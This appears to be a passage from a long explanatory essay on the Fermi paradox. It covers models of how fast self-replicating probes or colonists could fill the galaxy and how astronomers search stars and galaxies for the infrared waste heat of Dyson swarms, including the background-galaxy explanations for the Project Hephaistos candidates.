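The other danger is dust, because at 99 per cent of light speed a grain of about a billionth of a gram hits with the energy of a grenade. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that about 31 probes would have to be sent to each of the most distant galaxies for one to arrive, and they round this up to 40. The number grows exponentially with the amount of dust, so ten times as much dust would raise it to about 700 trillion unshielded probes per galaxy. Dust would be much less of a problem for slower probes and for trips to nearer galaxies.

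Running the same calculation backwards gives the number of galaxies from which travellers could already have reached us. That number is 263,000 if they left a billion years ago at half the speed of light, and 388 million if they left five billion years ago at 99 per cent of the speed of light.

Travel between galaxies would also create a new reason to leave. Because the universe is expanding, a group that fled fast enough could get so far ahead that nobody could ever catch it. A government that wanted to stop dissidents from escaping would have to send its own probes ahead of them. Armstrong and Sandberg suggest that even a civilisation with no other use for distant galaxies might occupy them for this reason, though its guards could be small and hard to see.

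### What exploratory engineering can show

Armstrong and Sandberg call their method exploratory engineering. They look for designs that known physics allows and that future engineers could plausibly build, without claiming that anyone would build those particular designs. Sandberg told Muehlhauser that they even considered a "steampunk" swarm of iron mirrors, boilers and turbines, to check that the project could go ahead if Mercury lacked the elements for large numbers of solar panels.

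This is a good way to test premise 2, because one workable design is enough to show that someone could dismantle a planet. It also gives a rough upper limit on the time, since the builders might know a faster design. The numbers don't need to be very precise. Even if Armstrong and Sandberg's schedule for Mercury were too short by a factor of 100,000, the work would take about three million years, a small fraction of the galaxy's history.

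But a design on paper can fail in ways its designers didn't think of, as the melting machinery on Mercury shows. Armstrong and Sandberg reply that most of their steps have alternatives, such as shielding a probe instead of sending spares. That is true of the rockets, the launchers and the choice of planet, but less true of self-replication, which every version of the plan needs.

Sandberg acknowledges the gap. He told Muehlhauser that NASA's study of a lunar factory was "ancient by now", and asked for better designs of factories that can make all their own parts from materials common in space. He has also said that he doesn't know how to work out how many machines of each kind to build at each stage. Bacteria can copy themselves in warm water with food nearby, but nobody has yet shown that a machine can do it from bare rock in a vacuum.

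## How long would it take to fill the galaxy?

The time an expander would need to fill the galaxy depends on its ships' speed and range and on how long each colony waits before launching ships of its own. Estimates range from less than a million years to more than the galaxy's age, mainly because people disagree about the wait.

### Hops and pauses

Suppose that ships hop d light-years at a speed v, and that each new colony needs T years before it can launch the next ship. The flight takes d/v years, so the settlement front moves forward d light-years every d/v + T years. Its speed is therefore

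d / (d/v + T)

At a tenth of the speed of light, a hop of ten light-years takes 100 years, and crossing the galaxy takes 10,000 such hops.

| Pause at each stop | Front speed, as a share of light speed | Time to cross the galaxy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 1 million years |
| 400 years | 2% | 5 million years |
| 10,000 years | 0.1% | about 100 million years |
| 1 million years | 0.001% | 10 billion years |

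Once the pause is much longer than the flight, faster ships hardly shorten the crossing. With a 10,000-year pause, ships travelling at 99 per cent of the speed of light would shorten it by less than 1 per cent. Longer hops shorten it much more because the colonists stop less often. Hops of 100 light-years with the same pause would cut the crossing to 11 million years.

Carroll-Nellenback, Frank and colleagues (2019) derive the same formula in *The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect*, then allow for stars being scattered at random. If a ship heads for a random star within its range, the average hop is three-quarters of the range, which lengthens the crossing by up to a third.

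It is easy to overlook how long probes might pause between journeys. Ivliev concludes that probes travelling at 1 per cent of the speed of light would need at most a thousandth of the galaxy's age to cross it, even with infrequent launches and many failures. If they paused for 10,000 years after every ten light-years, the crossing would take 110 million years. That is about a hundredth of the galaxy's age, so they would still have had plenty of time to get here.

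### Hart and Tipler

Hart imagined humans sending expeditions to the 100 nearest stars, all within 20 light-years. The colonies they founded would later send out their own. He had the ships travel at a tenth of the speed of light because the fuel seemed manageable. A fusion rocket that turned a third of its energy into motion would need about nine times its own weight in fuel to reach that speed and stop again. He got his figure of 650,000 years by assuming no pauses between voyages, and added that pauses about as long as the voyages would roughly double the time. Even with such pauses, a colony founded on a bare planet 20 light-years away would be launching starships after 200 years.

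Hart needed this estimate to rule out temporal explanations, in which extraterrestrials exist but haven't had time to reach us. He divided the galaxy's 10 billion years into units of 2 million years, which he thought ample time for explorers to get here. If others are on their way, the first spacefaring species took about 5,000 units to appear, and we followed within one. Hart thought this too great a coincidence to believe.

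The coincidence is less remarkable if crossing the galaxy takes longer. If a crossing takes 300 million years, the galaxy's history is only about 33 crossing times long, and if it takes 10 billion years, there is no coincidence to explain. A slow enough expansion front would therefore make the temporal explanation plausible.

Tipler's estimate of under 300 million years is much longer than Hart's because Tipler assumed rockets like those of his own day. Crossing the galaxy in that time requires an average speed of about 100 kilometres a second. At that speed, a ten-light-year hop takes 30,000 years, so a probe could spend 1,000 years copying itself after each hop and lengthen the crossing by only about 3 per cent. Tipler also allowed for failures. In a passage that Centauri Dreams quotes, he says the senders need only build enough probes to make sure at least one copies itself in another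 system.

### Newman and Sagan's diffusion model

In *Galactic Civilizations* (1978, revised as a journal article in 1981), Newman and Sagan accused Hart of confusing the speed of a ship with the speed of a settlement front. This was a little unfair, since Hart had allowed for pauses, but they had good reason to expect longer ones. They described America's exploration of the Solar System as a fifth-order Phoenician venture. The Phoenicians settled Carthage, the Carthaginians settled ports in Iberia, the Iberians reached America, and the United States launched the spacecraft. Each colony took centuries or millennia to become able to mount its own expeditions, and its parent declined in the meantime.

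They modelled this with an equation from population biology. A simpler form of it had described the spread of muskrats across central Europe after 1905. In one dimension, Newman and Sagan's version is

∂ρ/∂t = γρ(1 − ρ/ρ<sub>s</sub>) + ∂/∂x [D(ρ/ρ<sub>s</sub>)<sup>N</sup> ∂ρ/∂x]

Here ρ is the population density at position x and time t, and ρ<sub>s</sub> is the highest density the environment can support. The first term on the right is local growth, at a rate γ that falls to zero as a world fills up. The second term is migration from crowded places to emptier ones. D measures how readily people migrate, and N sets how strongly crowding encourages them to leave.

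The population spreads as a wave at a speed of 2√(Dγ) when N = 0 and √(Dγ/2) when N = 1. Both speeds are proportional to the square root of the growth rate, so a population that grows a hundredth as fast spreads a tenth as fast.

Population growth affects how fast the front moves because only the worlds at the edge advance it. A new world starts with few colonists, who have to multiply before many of their descendants will leave. Crowded worlds far behind the front don't help, because their neighbours are also full. Eric Jones, who later gathered accounts of Fermi's lunch, let all the full worlds in his simulations send out colonists. According to Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues, he found that the front moved at 6 per cent of the ships' speed.

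Newman and Sagan's typical figures were a population growth rate of 0.01 per cent a year, about one person in 100 million emigrating each year, and habitable planets about ten light-years apart. Earth would have roughly that emigration rate if it sent a space city of 10,000 people to another star every century. The front would then move at about a millionth of a parsec a year, or one kilometre a second, which is slower than the Voyager spacecraft. It would take about 30 billion years to cross the galaxy.

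Newman and Sagan explained why nobody is here by how long the nearest civilisation would take to reach us, not how long it would take to cross the whole galaxy. They assumed that civilisations are common, so the nearest should be fairly close. But even that one would have to keep colonising for more than 30 million years, and settle over 200,000 planetary systems, before it reached ours. (Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues give this minimum time in the published version as 3 million years.) With no population growth, it would need 13 billion years. Newman and Sagan concluded that nobody has colonised the Earth because there are too many other worlds to colonise first.

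The result depends heavily on the low growth rate. Newman and Sagan argued that any long-lived civilisation must have one, because otherwise it would overcrowd its planet and run out of resources. *Population Explosion and Interstellar Expansion* (von Hoerner, 1975) had already argued that settling other stars can't relieve this pressure, even with perfect technology. But settlers on an empty planet needn't limit their numbers as they would on a full one. Newman and Sagan's typical rate is only a sixth of the rate they report for humans in the centuries before 1750, when people had neither modern medicine nor an empty planet to settle.

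Their equation also models colonists as spread smoothly through space, although the colonists live on separate planets. With their typical figures, the colonization front would be only a few hundredths of a light-year thick, while the planets are ten light-years apart, so the approximation is poor.

The hop formula avoids this problem. Suppose 10,000 settlers land on an empty planet and launch their first ship when they number 10 billion. At 0.01 per cent growth a year, that takes about 138,000 years. With ships travelling at a tenth of the speed of light, crossing the galaxy would then take 1.4 billion years, well within the galaxy's age. At 1 per cent growth, the settlers would launch after 1,400 years, and crossing the galaxy would take only 15 million years.

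### Landis's percolation model

Newman and Sagan's front moves slowly, but it never stops while the civilisation lasts. Geoffrey Landis (1998), in *The Fermi Paradox: An Approach Based on Percolation Theory*, showed how an expansion could stall or leave gaps. Percolation theory describes, for example, whether water can seep through porous rock.

Landis made two main assumptions. The first is that ships have a maximum range, so a colony can reach only its neighbours. The second is that each colony soon develops an independent culture, because messages between stars take so long. That culture has a probability P of founding further colonies.

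Suppose the stars form a cubic grid, in which each has six neighbours. Settlers reach a new colony from one of them, leaving five to colonise. If all five were always empty, P would have to be above 20 per cent for the average colony to found more than one further colonising civilisation. But several colonies share neighbours, which raises the threshold to about 31 per cent.

Below the threshold, every expansion eventually dies out, surrounded by colonies that have no interest in going further. Well above it, colonisers fill everything except small pockets enclosed by non-colonisers. Near the threshold, both the settled and the empty regions can be very large. Earth could be in an empty region even if the galaxy contains many spacefaring civilisations.

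An earlier simulation, *Computer simulation of cultural drift* (1984), produced similar results. It modelled cultures that change at random in matters of little practical value to their members. The simulated interstellar civilisations were irregular in shape, expanded more slowly than in other models and left habitable worlds uncolonised even near their home planets.

Landis's empty pockets last only if non-colonisers never change their minds, and Hart had already objected to assumptions of that kind. He imagined a civilisation on a planet of Vega that was too absorbed in spiritual contemplation to visit Earth in 600,000 BC. Its descendants a thousand years later, or a thousand years after that, might have been less spiritual and more interested in travel. If a colony has a 1 per cent chance of taking up colonisation in any 10,000-year period, the chance that it hasn't done so after 10 million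 years is about 4 in 100,000. If even one colony on the edge of an empty pocket changed its mind, it could start filling the pocket.

Colonies may also resemble their founders more than Landis assumes. In his model, a colony founded by an enthusiastic coloniser is no more likely to colonise than any other. If enthusiasm is even partly inherited, the selection Hanson described will raise P at the front, where it affects further expansion.

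### Moving stars and dying colonies

The stars in Landis's model also don't move. Real stars near the Sun drift past one another at about 30 kilometres a second. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues included this motion in their equations and simulations of a settlement front.

They also assumed that settlers can use only a fraction f of star systems. They call this the Aurora effect, after Kim Stanley Robinson's novel *Aurora*, in which settlers reach a habitable world and find that they can't live there. In the simulations, settlement spreads freely if a typical system's fourth-nearest usable neighbour is within the ships' range. That requires about 38 per cent of systems to be usable if the range is 10 light-years, but only 3 per cent if it is 23 light-years.

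When usable systems are scarcer than this, settlers may have to wait until one drifts within range. The average wait is

T<sub>c</sub> = 1/(π f ρ d<sup>2</sup> v<sub>s</sub>)

where ρ is now the density of star systems (0.0023 per cubic light-year near the Sun), d is the ships' range and v<sub>s</sub> is the average speed of the stars. If 3 per cent of systems are usable and ships can go ten light-years, the wait is about 460,000 years.

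Even so, the front can't stall for long, because settled stars carry their colonies with them as they move. The fastest stars travel at around 100 kilometres a second and would take settlers across the galaxy in about 300 million years. In the model, the crossing never takes longer than that, no matter how slow or short-range the ships are or how few systems are usable. Tipler also estimated 300 million years, but he based his figure on the speed of rockets.

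Filling in the systems behind the front takes longer than crossing the galaxy, but settling 100 billion systems requires only about 37 doublings. The galaxy is therefore old enough to be full unless each doubling takes more than 270 million years. If every system were usable, a settled system would wait that long for another star to pass within range only if its ships couldn't travel more than about a fourteenth of a light-year.

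These results support Hart and Tipler, but Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues then let the colonies die. Let X be the share of usable systems that are settled, T<sub>l</sub> the average time between a colony's opportunities to launch, and T<sub>s</sub> the average lifetime of a colony. Then

dX/dt = X(1 − X)/T<sub>l</sub> − X/T<sub>s</sub>

The first term is new settlement, which slows as empty systems run out, and the second is colonies dying. The two balance when

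X = 1 − T<sub>l</sub>/T<sub>s</sub>

If colonies last a million years and can launch every half a million years, half the usable systems are empty at any time. If colonies die before they can launch, the occupied share falls to zero.

In one simulation run, clusters of tens of systems survived even though colonies lasted 125,000 years on average and had to wait about 210,000 years to launch, so all of them should have died out. The clusters survived where usable systems happened to be close together, because neighbours kept resettling the ones that died. Large empty regions surrounded the clusters, and a system had about an 89 per cent chance of going a million years without being settled.

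A galaxy with many interstellar civilisations could therefore leave Earth alone for a long time. In another example from Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues, 3 per cent of systems are usable, colonies last a million years, and the chance that nobody settled Earth in the past million years is about one in ten. They chose that period because of the length of their simulations and because an older settlement might have left no obvious trace. A settlement that lasted 10,000 years, 4 billion years ago, would almost certainly be undetectable in the rocks today.

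The odds of being left alone fall quickly over longer periods. If each million years is independent, a one-in-ten chance of being left alone for a million years becomes one in 10 billion for ten million. Even an 89 per cent chance falls to about one in 100,000 over 100 million years. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues acknowledge this decline, although they expect it to be less steep in longer simulations. Their explanation therefore works best for visitors who leave little behind.

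### Would an unbounded consumer be slow?

In *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026), the astronomer David Kipping objects to this line of work. He notes that adding parameters to the model can reconcile a populated galaxy with Hart's Fact A, but he defends the simpler version. His own model covers the whole universe with only three parameters. Universe Today reports that he takes the crossing time of the Milky Way to be between 300,000 and 20 million years.

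He is right that a model with enough adjustable parts can explain almost any observation. But leaving out pauses and colony deaths means assuming that the pauses are short and the colonies last. Whether that is reasonable depends on who is expanding.

They are fairly reasonable for an unbounded consumer. Newman and Sagan's front is slow because its settlers limit their numbers and wait until their planet fills up. A machine that wants more matter has no reason to do either. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) argues that a star system contains far more material than a probe needs to copy itself, so the system's carrying capacity doesn't affect how fast probes multiply. The machine could launch its first probes as soon as it had a working factory and convert the rest of the system afterwards. If each copy took 500 years, as Freitas estimated, and the probes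 travelled ten light-years at a time at a tenth of the speed of light, they would cross the galaxy in 6 million years.

An advanced mind might finish with each star system before moving on to the next. If it spent 120,000 years at each one, which is how long dismantling Mercury would take on the slow schedule, it would still cross the galaxy in 1.2 billion years.

Expansion doesn't slow much in Landis's model either. A mind that always wants another star will always try to found another colony, so P falls below 1 only because of accidents or changes in a colony's values. On the cubic grid, more than two-thirds of its colonies would have to fail or lose interest before the expansion stalled. Cultural drift is also less likely to stop the expansion because the colonists regard it as the purpose of their existence.

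The Aurora effect depends on settlers being selective about where they live. A consumer needs only starlight and something to mine, which most star systems probably offer, so f should be close to 1. Ships with a range of ten light-years would then never have to wait for stars to drift together. If each colony took 500 years to launch a probe and lasted 100,000 years, more than 99 per cent of systems would be occupied at any time. Even after a colony died, the planets it had taken apart would not be restored. Since the Solar System is intact, we have to explain why no consumer arrived in the past 4.5 billion years, not just the past million.

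The slower models would be more relevant if machines couldn't copy themselves and living crews had to settle the galaxy. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues cite Stephen Ashworth's estimate that a ship carrying 10,000 people at 5 per cent of the speed of light would need 6.9 × 10<sup>24</sup> joules, about six years' output for a civilisation of 900 billion people spread across its planetary system. Such a civilisation might build few ships and lose interest if the early settlements failed. A Dyson swarm that turned a third of the Sun's light into power would produce the same energy in about a twentieth of a second. A civilisation with such a swarm would have ample energy for the ships, but it would still have to keep the crews alive for centuries.

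Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues point out that Fact A implies an empty Milky Way only if settlement is very efficient. If it is, any other galaxy where a technological civilisation arose long enough ago should be thoroughly settled by now, and astronomers might be able to detect the settlement.

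## What would a consumed star or galaxy look like, and has one been found?

A consumed star or galaxy would be faint in visible light and unusually bright in the infrared. Astronomers have searched millions of stars and about 100,000 galaxies for this combination. They have found no consumed galaxies. They found a few promising stars, but for at least two of these, the extra infrared light comes from a distant galaxy almost directly behind the star.

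### Why captured starlight comes back as heat

A swarm that kept its waste heat would get hotter until its machinery failed, so it has to radiate the heat into space. Once its temperature is steady, the swarm gives off energy as fast as it absorbs energy, unless it stores some.

The temperature depends on how much surface the swarm has to radiate from. If collectors completely surround a star of luminosity L at a distance r, and radiate only outwards, then

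L = 4πr<sup>2</sup>σT<sup>4</sup>

where T is their temperature and σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant. Around the Sun, such a swarm would be at about 394 kelvin if it were as far out as the Earth, and at 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature, if it were 1.7 times as far. The Sun's own light is brightest at a wavelength of about half a micron (a thousandth of a millimetre). An object at 300 kelvin is brightest near 10 microns, in the mid-infrared.

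Builders would gain little by making the swarm much colder than 300 kelvin. Machines that release their heat at that temperature can turn at most about 95 per cent of sunlight into useful work. At 100 kelvin the maximum rises to about 98 per cent, but the swarm needs 81 times as much surface.

Jason Wright and colleagues worked out the standard energy accounts for a swarm in 2014, and Curtis, Rowland and colleagues (2026), in *The G Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. V*, use them to search galaxies. The method is called AGENT, after its symbols α, γ, ε, ν′ and T. Energy in must equal energy out:

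α + ε = γ + ν′

Here α is the covering fraction, the share of the starlight that the swarm absorbs, and ε is energy from any other source, such as a black hole. The swarm gives off γ as heat at temperature T, and ν′ in other forms, such as radio beams. All four are fractions of the total starlight. Searches usually assume that ε and ν′ are negligible, so that γ = α. The light that leaves the system at wavelength λ is then

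(1 − α)L<sub>λ</sub> + αL × πB<sub>λ</sub>(T)/(σT<sup>4</sup>)

where L<sub>λ</sub> is the original starlight at that wavelength, L is the total starlight at all wavelengths, and B<sub>λ</sub>(T) is the spectrum of an ideal radiator at temperature T. Raising α dims the starlight and adds the same amount of energy to a bump in the infrared. Changing T moves the bump to other wavelengths. Astronomers calculate the result for many pairs of α and T, then look for the pair that best matches the brightness they measured.

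The bump should be easy to see around a single star, because stars give off little of their light in the mid-infrared. A 300-kelvin swarm that caught 1 per cent of a Sun-like star's light would dim the star by only 1 per cent in visible light, but make it almost seven times as bright at 12 microns.

Dust, which is common, also absorbs starlight and gives it off as heat. Astronomers can therefore use an infrared excess to decide where to look, but it isn't evidence of machines until they have ruled out dust.

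### Seven odd red dwarfs

Project Hephaistos, a search led from Uppsala University in Sweden, applied this test to stars. The team combined visible-light measurements from the Gaia satellite with infrared measurements from the 2MASS survey and the WISE satellite. Their first paper, by Matías Suazo and colleagues in 2022, covered stars out to about 16,000 light-years. It set only weak limits, except on swarms that block a very large fraction of their star's light, because young stars still wrapped in dust look much like stars surrounded by swarms. In 2024 the team narrowed the search to about 5 million stars within 300 parsecs (roughly 1,000 light-years), excluded those that seemed young, and published the remaining seven as candidates.

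All seven are M dwarfs, which are small, cool and very common stars, and all are brighter than expected at 12 and 22 microns. *Project Hephaistos* (Korn, Suazo and colleagues, 2026) lists the swarms that would best fit the measurements, which would have temperatures of 100 to 275 kelvin and catch 7 to 17 per cent of the starlight. Even if these swarms were real, the stars would be far from consumed, since at least 83 per cent of their light would still escape.

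The obvious natural explanation was dust from colliding planets or moons. Astronomers have found discs dusty enough to catch more than 1 per cent of a star's light, but mostly around stars larger than M dwarfs. The only known examples around M dwarfs belong to stars whose hydrogen glows red, a sign of youth. Korn and colleagues therefore took spectra of two of the candidates (A and D) and of three similar stars with weaker infrared signals (H, I and J). Only one star showed the hydrogen glow. It was faint, and they attributed it to ordinary stellar activity. The stars' masses, sizes and compositions also looked normal, so nothing about the stars themselves explained the infrared light.

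The other possibility was that the light came from something behind them. WISE blurs together everything within about 6 arcseconds (1/600 of a degree) at 12 microns, and within about 12 arcseconds at 22 microns. Some distant galaxies contain a giant black hole so deeply buried in hot dust that hardly any visible light gets out. If one of these "hot dust-obscured galaxies" lies behind an M dwarf, the star supplies the visible light and the galaxy supplies the mid-infrared light, so in the WISE data the two look like one star with a cool swarm.

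Tongtian Ren, Michael Garrett and Andrew Siemion found the first signs of this in 2024, in the form of radio sources near candidates A, B and G. M dwarfs rarely give off steady radio waves strong enough to detect, but black holes that are swallowing gas often do. Sharper radio observations then showed that the source near G is such a black hole, more than 5 arcseconds from the star, and that G's excess infrared light comes from the black hole's position.

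Ren, Garrett and colleagues (2026), in *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates*, extended the check to the other nine stars. They used Gaia to work out where each star was when WISE observed it in 2010, and measured how far the centre of the infrared light was from that position. They also looked for faint companions in deeper images. The evidence of contamination was clear for candidates B and C, suggestive for A, and marginal for E, F, H and J. D and I looked clean.

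By then, the James Webb Space Telescope (JWST), which has much sharper infrared vision than WISE, had observed D and E. Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026) report in *Project Hephaistos* that each star has a galaxy about one arcsecond away on the sky. A swarm as warm as the fits required would be so close to its star that it would span less than a hundredth of an arcsecond, so JWST would have seen a single point. JWST saw two objects in each case, and the spectra show that the infrared source in each pair is billions of light-years away.

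At 5.6 microns, each star supplies about 80 per cent of the light. At 15 microns, D's star supplies only about 2 per cent and E's about 10 per cent, and the galaxies supply the rest. Wherever the astronomers could separate a star's light from the galaxy's, the star was as bright as an ordinary M dwarf should be. D's galaxy seems to contain a buried black hole, but E's looks more like a dusty galaxy forming many stars.

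| Candidate | Fitted temperature | Fitted covering fraction | Evidence for a background galaxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 138 K | 8% | Radio source nearby |
| B | 275 K | 7% | Radio source that matches the infrared position |
| C | 187 K | 14% | Faint companion 3.6 arcseconds away |
| D | 178 K | 16% | Galaxy in JWST images |
| E | 180 K | 8% | Galaxy in JWST images |
| F | 176 K | 17% | Marginal |
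| G | 100 K | 13% | Active black hole more than 5 arcseconds away |

Background galaxies are now the leading explanation for all of them. Candidates F and I are the least settled, but D also looked clean before JWST observed it, so the clean result for I is only weak evidence against a background galaxy.

In 2024, Suazo and colleagues thought chance alignments could explain only a few of the candidates. They estimated that a star had about a 1.2-in-100,000 chance of having a suitable galaxy within 3.25 arcseconds. They multiplied this by the 200,000 stars in their sample that WISE had detected at both 12 and 22 microns, which gives two or three alignments. Zackrisson and colleagues point out that this was a mistake, because some of those stars may have been bright enough for WISE to detect only because a galaxy was adding its light. Starting with all 5 million stars gives about 60 alignments.

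Sixty is too many, since some of those galaxies would also show up in visible light and fail the project's other tests. Explaining all seven candidates requires at least one sufficiently red galaxy in every two square degrees of sky. Catalogues of hot dust-obscured galaxies list about one in every 30 square degrees, but most of these are brighter than the ones needed here. Zackrisson and colleagues think there could easily be ten times as many at the candidates' typical brightness, which would make up most of the difference.

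If none of the candidates has a swarm, the project has found none among 5 million stars. That would not show that fewer than one star in 1.7 million has a swarm, because the selection could have discarded real ones. For example, the project used changes in brightness to help identify young stars, but collectors passing in front of a star could also make it flicker. A completely enclosed star would not have been in the sample, because the search began with stars Gaia had detected in visible light.

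### Whole galaxies

An untouched Solar System is evidence only about expanders that could have reached it. Galaxy surveys can also detect expanders that filled their own galaxy and never left it. Curtis and colleagues expect almost every galaxy to be either untouched or full, because filling one takes such a small part of the galaxy's lifetime.

In 2015, Roger Griffith and colleagues searched WISE data on about 100,000 galaxies and found none that turned more than 85 per cent of its starlight into warm waste heat. From this result, we can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about one in 33,000 such galaxies does so.

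They could not test for much lower covering fractions because they selected galaxies by infrared colour. Galaxies forming many stars are full of warm dust, and so are many active galactic nuclei (the bright centres of galaxies whose black holes are pulling in gas). Both can look like galaxies with swarms around half their stars when judged by colour alone. Curtis and colleagues put the practical limit of this method at covering fractions of 50 to 80 per cent.

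In 2016, Brian Lacki searched for galaxies enclosed in an opaque screen only slightly warmer than the universe's background radiation, which is about 3 kelvin. Such a galaxy would shine in microwaves, and the Planck satellite's catalogue contains nothing with the right spectrum. The search covered roughly 3 million galaxies, including those like the Milky Way out to about 2.3 billion light-years. Lacki concluded that galaxy-spanning civilisations effectively do not exist in the observable universe. That conclusion is too strong, because his result applies only to galaxies that are completely enclosed and very cold.

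### How low can the limits go?

Huang, Tao and Zhang (2026), in *WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies*, published much lower figures for 19,617 nearby galaxies. They take all the light that WISE measured from a galaxy at 12 or 22 microns, add three times the measurement error, and calculate how much waste heat there could be if machines produced all of it. The real amount is almost certainly no higher than this. For a typical galaxy, the upper limit is 500 to 900 million times the Sun's luminosity, depending on the temperature of the swarm. They divide this by 30 billion Suns, roughly the luminosity of the Milky Way, and get covering fractions of 1.7 to 2.9 per cent.

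Curtis and colleagues object that these percentages don't describe any actual galaxy, because they combine the cap for a typical galaxy with the starlight of a different one, the Milky Way. The method also can't find a swarm, since it doesn't separate waste heat from the light of stars and dust. Huang and colleagues also removed every galaxy with colours like those of an active nucleus or a burst of star formation, and a heavily converted galaxy might have those same colours.

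Huang and colleagues accept that the last step could have removed a real host, but say their limits hardly change if they leave those galaxies in. Their main limit is that at most about one nearby galaxy in 6,200 turns 21 per cent or more of a Milky Way's starlight into waste heat at 300 kelvin.

The count behind this limit is circular. It includes a galaxy only if its cap is below the 21 per cent threshold, so none of the included galaxies could exceed the threshold. A galaxy that really produced that much waste heat would be too bright in the infrared to have a cap that low, and would always be left out. The caps do show that about 95 per cent of the galaxies produce less waste heat than this. The other 980 or so are probably just dusty, but the caps alone can't confirm it.

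Curtis and colleagues studied only 129 galaxies, but modelled each one in detail. They used its brightness in up to 24 bands, from the ultraviolet to the mid-infrared, to fit its stars, dust and active nucleus together with a possible swarm. The ultraviolet and visible light show how many stars a galaxy has and how much dust is blocking them, which can be used to estimate how much infrared light the dust should give off. A swarm would absorb starlight and add infrared light beyond that amount.

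To test the method, they added artificial 300-kelvin swarms to the data for all 129 galaxies at eleven covering fractions, from zero to 50 per cent of the starlight, which made 1,419 cases. They counted a detection only if including a swarm in the model improved the fit by clearly more than expected from adding two adjustable numbers, α and T. In elliptical galaxies, which mostly have little dust and form few new stars, they detected half of the artificial swarms once the covering fraction reached 4 to 5 per cent. In spirals, which are dustier, it had to reach about 20 per cent.

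The search detected no swarms in the real data. For every galaxy, adding a swarm to the model improved the fit too little to justify the extra parameters. Mrk 273, a dusty pair of merging galaxies, came closest.

The amount of waste heat that could still be present varies by galaxy. For the 29 old, quiet galaxies without a dominant active nucleus, the typical upper limit on the covering fraction is 0.3 per cent. About half of all 129 galaxies have limits of 5 per cent or less, but a few with dusty active nuclei have limits of 50 to 70 per cent. The 0.3 per cent limit is lower than the 4 to 5 per cent needed for a detection because it takes more evidence to claim that a swarm exists than to limit how large one could be.

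The tests also give a limit on how common swarms are. At a covering fraction of 25 per cent, Curtis and colleagues detected 112 of the 129 artificial swarms. If a share f of real galaxies had swarms like that, the chance of detecting none would be about

(1 − f)<sup>112</sup>

which falls to 5 per cent when f is 2.6 per cent. So fewer than 2.6 per cent of galaxies like these have 25 per cent swarms, with 95 per cent confidence. For swarms that catch 5 per cent of the starlight, the limit is only 14.6 per cent of galaxies, because the method detected just 19 of the artificial ones.

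### Telling machines from black holes

Active nuclei are the hardest alternative explanation to rule out. In the nearby galaxy M77, whose nucleus is very dusty, the full model can replace almost the entire nucleus with a swarm at 478 kelvin that catches 18 per cent of the starlight. A black hole heats mainly the middle of a galaxy, whereas a civilisation spread across it should give off heat wherever there are stars, so Curtis and colleagues also fitted M77 without its centre. In the outer part, the fitted swarm caught 10 per cent of the starlight, with an uncertainty that includes zero.

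A consumed galaxy could also be mistaken for a natural one. When Curtis and colleagues used a model without swarms to fit elliptical galaxies that contained large artificial swarms, the fit compensated by adding a bright active nucleus and a burst of recent star formation that weren't there. Astronomers might therefore already have catalogued a consumed galaxy as an active one.

Astronomers could use hydrogen gas to check whether dust explains a galaxy's strong infrared glow. The gas emits red and blue light in a known ratio, about 2.86 to 1 when no dust is in the way. Dust blocks blue light more than red, so enough dust to explain the infrared glow should also raise the ratio noticeably. A swarm that catches light from all kinds of stars equally would dim both colors by the same proportion and leave the ratio unchanged. Astronomers already have visible spectra and WISE measurements for millions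 of galaxies, so without building a new telescope they could look for ones whose ratio is too low for dust to explain their infrared light.

### What is ruled out so far

An unbounded consumer would be expected to convert nearly all the starlight in its galaxy, and the surveys provide their strongest evidence against this case. Griffith and colleagues' search shows that such galaxies are rare at best if their machines run at around 300 kelvin.

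The evidence is weaker for galaxies that are only half converted. In some of the settlement models with dying colonies, half of the usable systems are empty at any time, so about half of the starlight might escape. The colour searches could easily miss such a galaxy. Curtis and colleagues would probably have detected half-conversion in nearly all of their 129 galaxies, but that sample is too small to show that it occurs in fewer than about one galaxy in 40.

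Civilisations that stop early would be invisible in searches of whole galaxies. A mind that stopped at a million stars like the Sun would capture about 0.003 per cent of the light of a galaxy like ours, roughly a hundredth of the tightest upper limit set for any galaxy. Curtis and colleagues calculated that an astronomer in the Large Magellanic Cloud, a small neighbour of the Milky Way, could confidently detect us with their method only after we had enclosed the equivalent of every star within 5 to 10 parsecs of the Sun.

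Colder swarms could also go undetected. Curtis and colleagues' limits apply only above 100 kelvin, and Huang and colleagues' only from 150 to 600 kelvin. Lacki's microwave search covers the coldest swarms, so a galaxy with swarms at 50 kelvin would fall between these temperature ranges, and its heat would look like that of ordinary cold dust.

Small machines are hard to find even in the Solar System. The Vera Rubin Observatory, the most powerful telescope now mapping asteroids, can detect a dark object in the asteroid belt in a single exposure only if it is at least a couple of hundred metres wide. Freitas's 450-tonne factory would be far smaller, so undetected probes might still be here, as Ellery concedes.

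Light also takes time to reach us, so we see a typical galaxy in Huang and colleagues' sample as it was about 270 million years ago. A civilisation that began to fill that galaxy 200 million years ago would not be visible yet. This delay hides only the last few per cent of a galaxy's history. It matters more for civilisations that spread between galaxies at nearly the speed of light, because they would reach us soon after the first light from their expansion.

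## Could heavy users of resources be there and go unseen?

An unenclosed star sends almost all of its energy into empty space. An unbounded consumer living nearby would need a reason to let that happen. Several physicists and futurists have suggested reasons, most of which start from the energy that computing takes.

### Landauer's limit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information releases at least this much heat:

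E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature of whatever absorbs the heat. Erasing an unknown bit, which could be 0 or 1, sets it to 0. This lowers the memory's entropy (a measure of how many ways its parts could be arranged) by k ln 2. Total entropy can't fall, so the entropy of the surroundings must rise by at least that much. The colder the surroundings are, the less heat is needed to raise their entropy by that amount.

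| Surroundings | Temperature | Bits erased per joule, at most |
|---|---|---|
| A warm room | 300 K | 3.5 × 10<sup>20</sup> |
| A cold gas cloud between the stars | 10 K | 1.0 × 10<sup>22</sup> |
| The universe's background radiation today | 2.7 K | 3.9 × 10<sup>22</sup> |
| The background in about 270 billion years | 10<sup>−8</sup> K | 1.0 × 10<sup>31</sup> |
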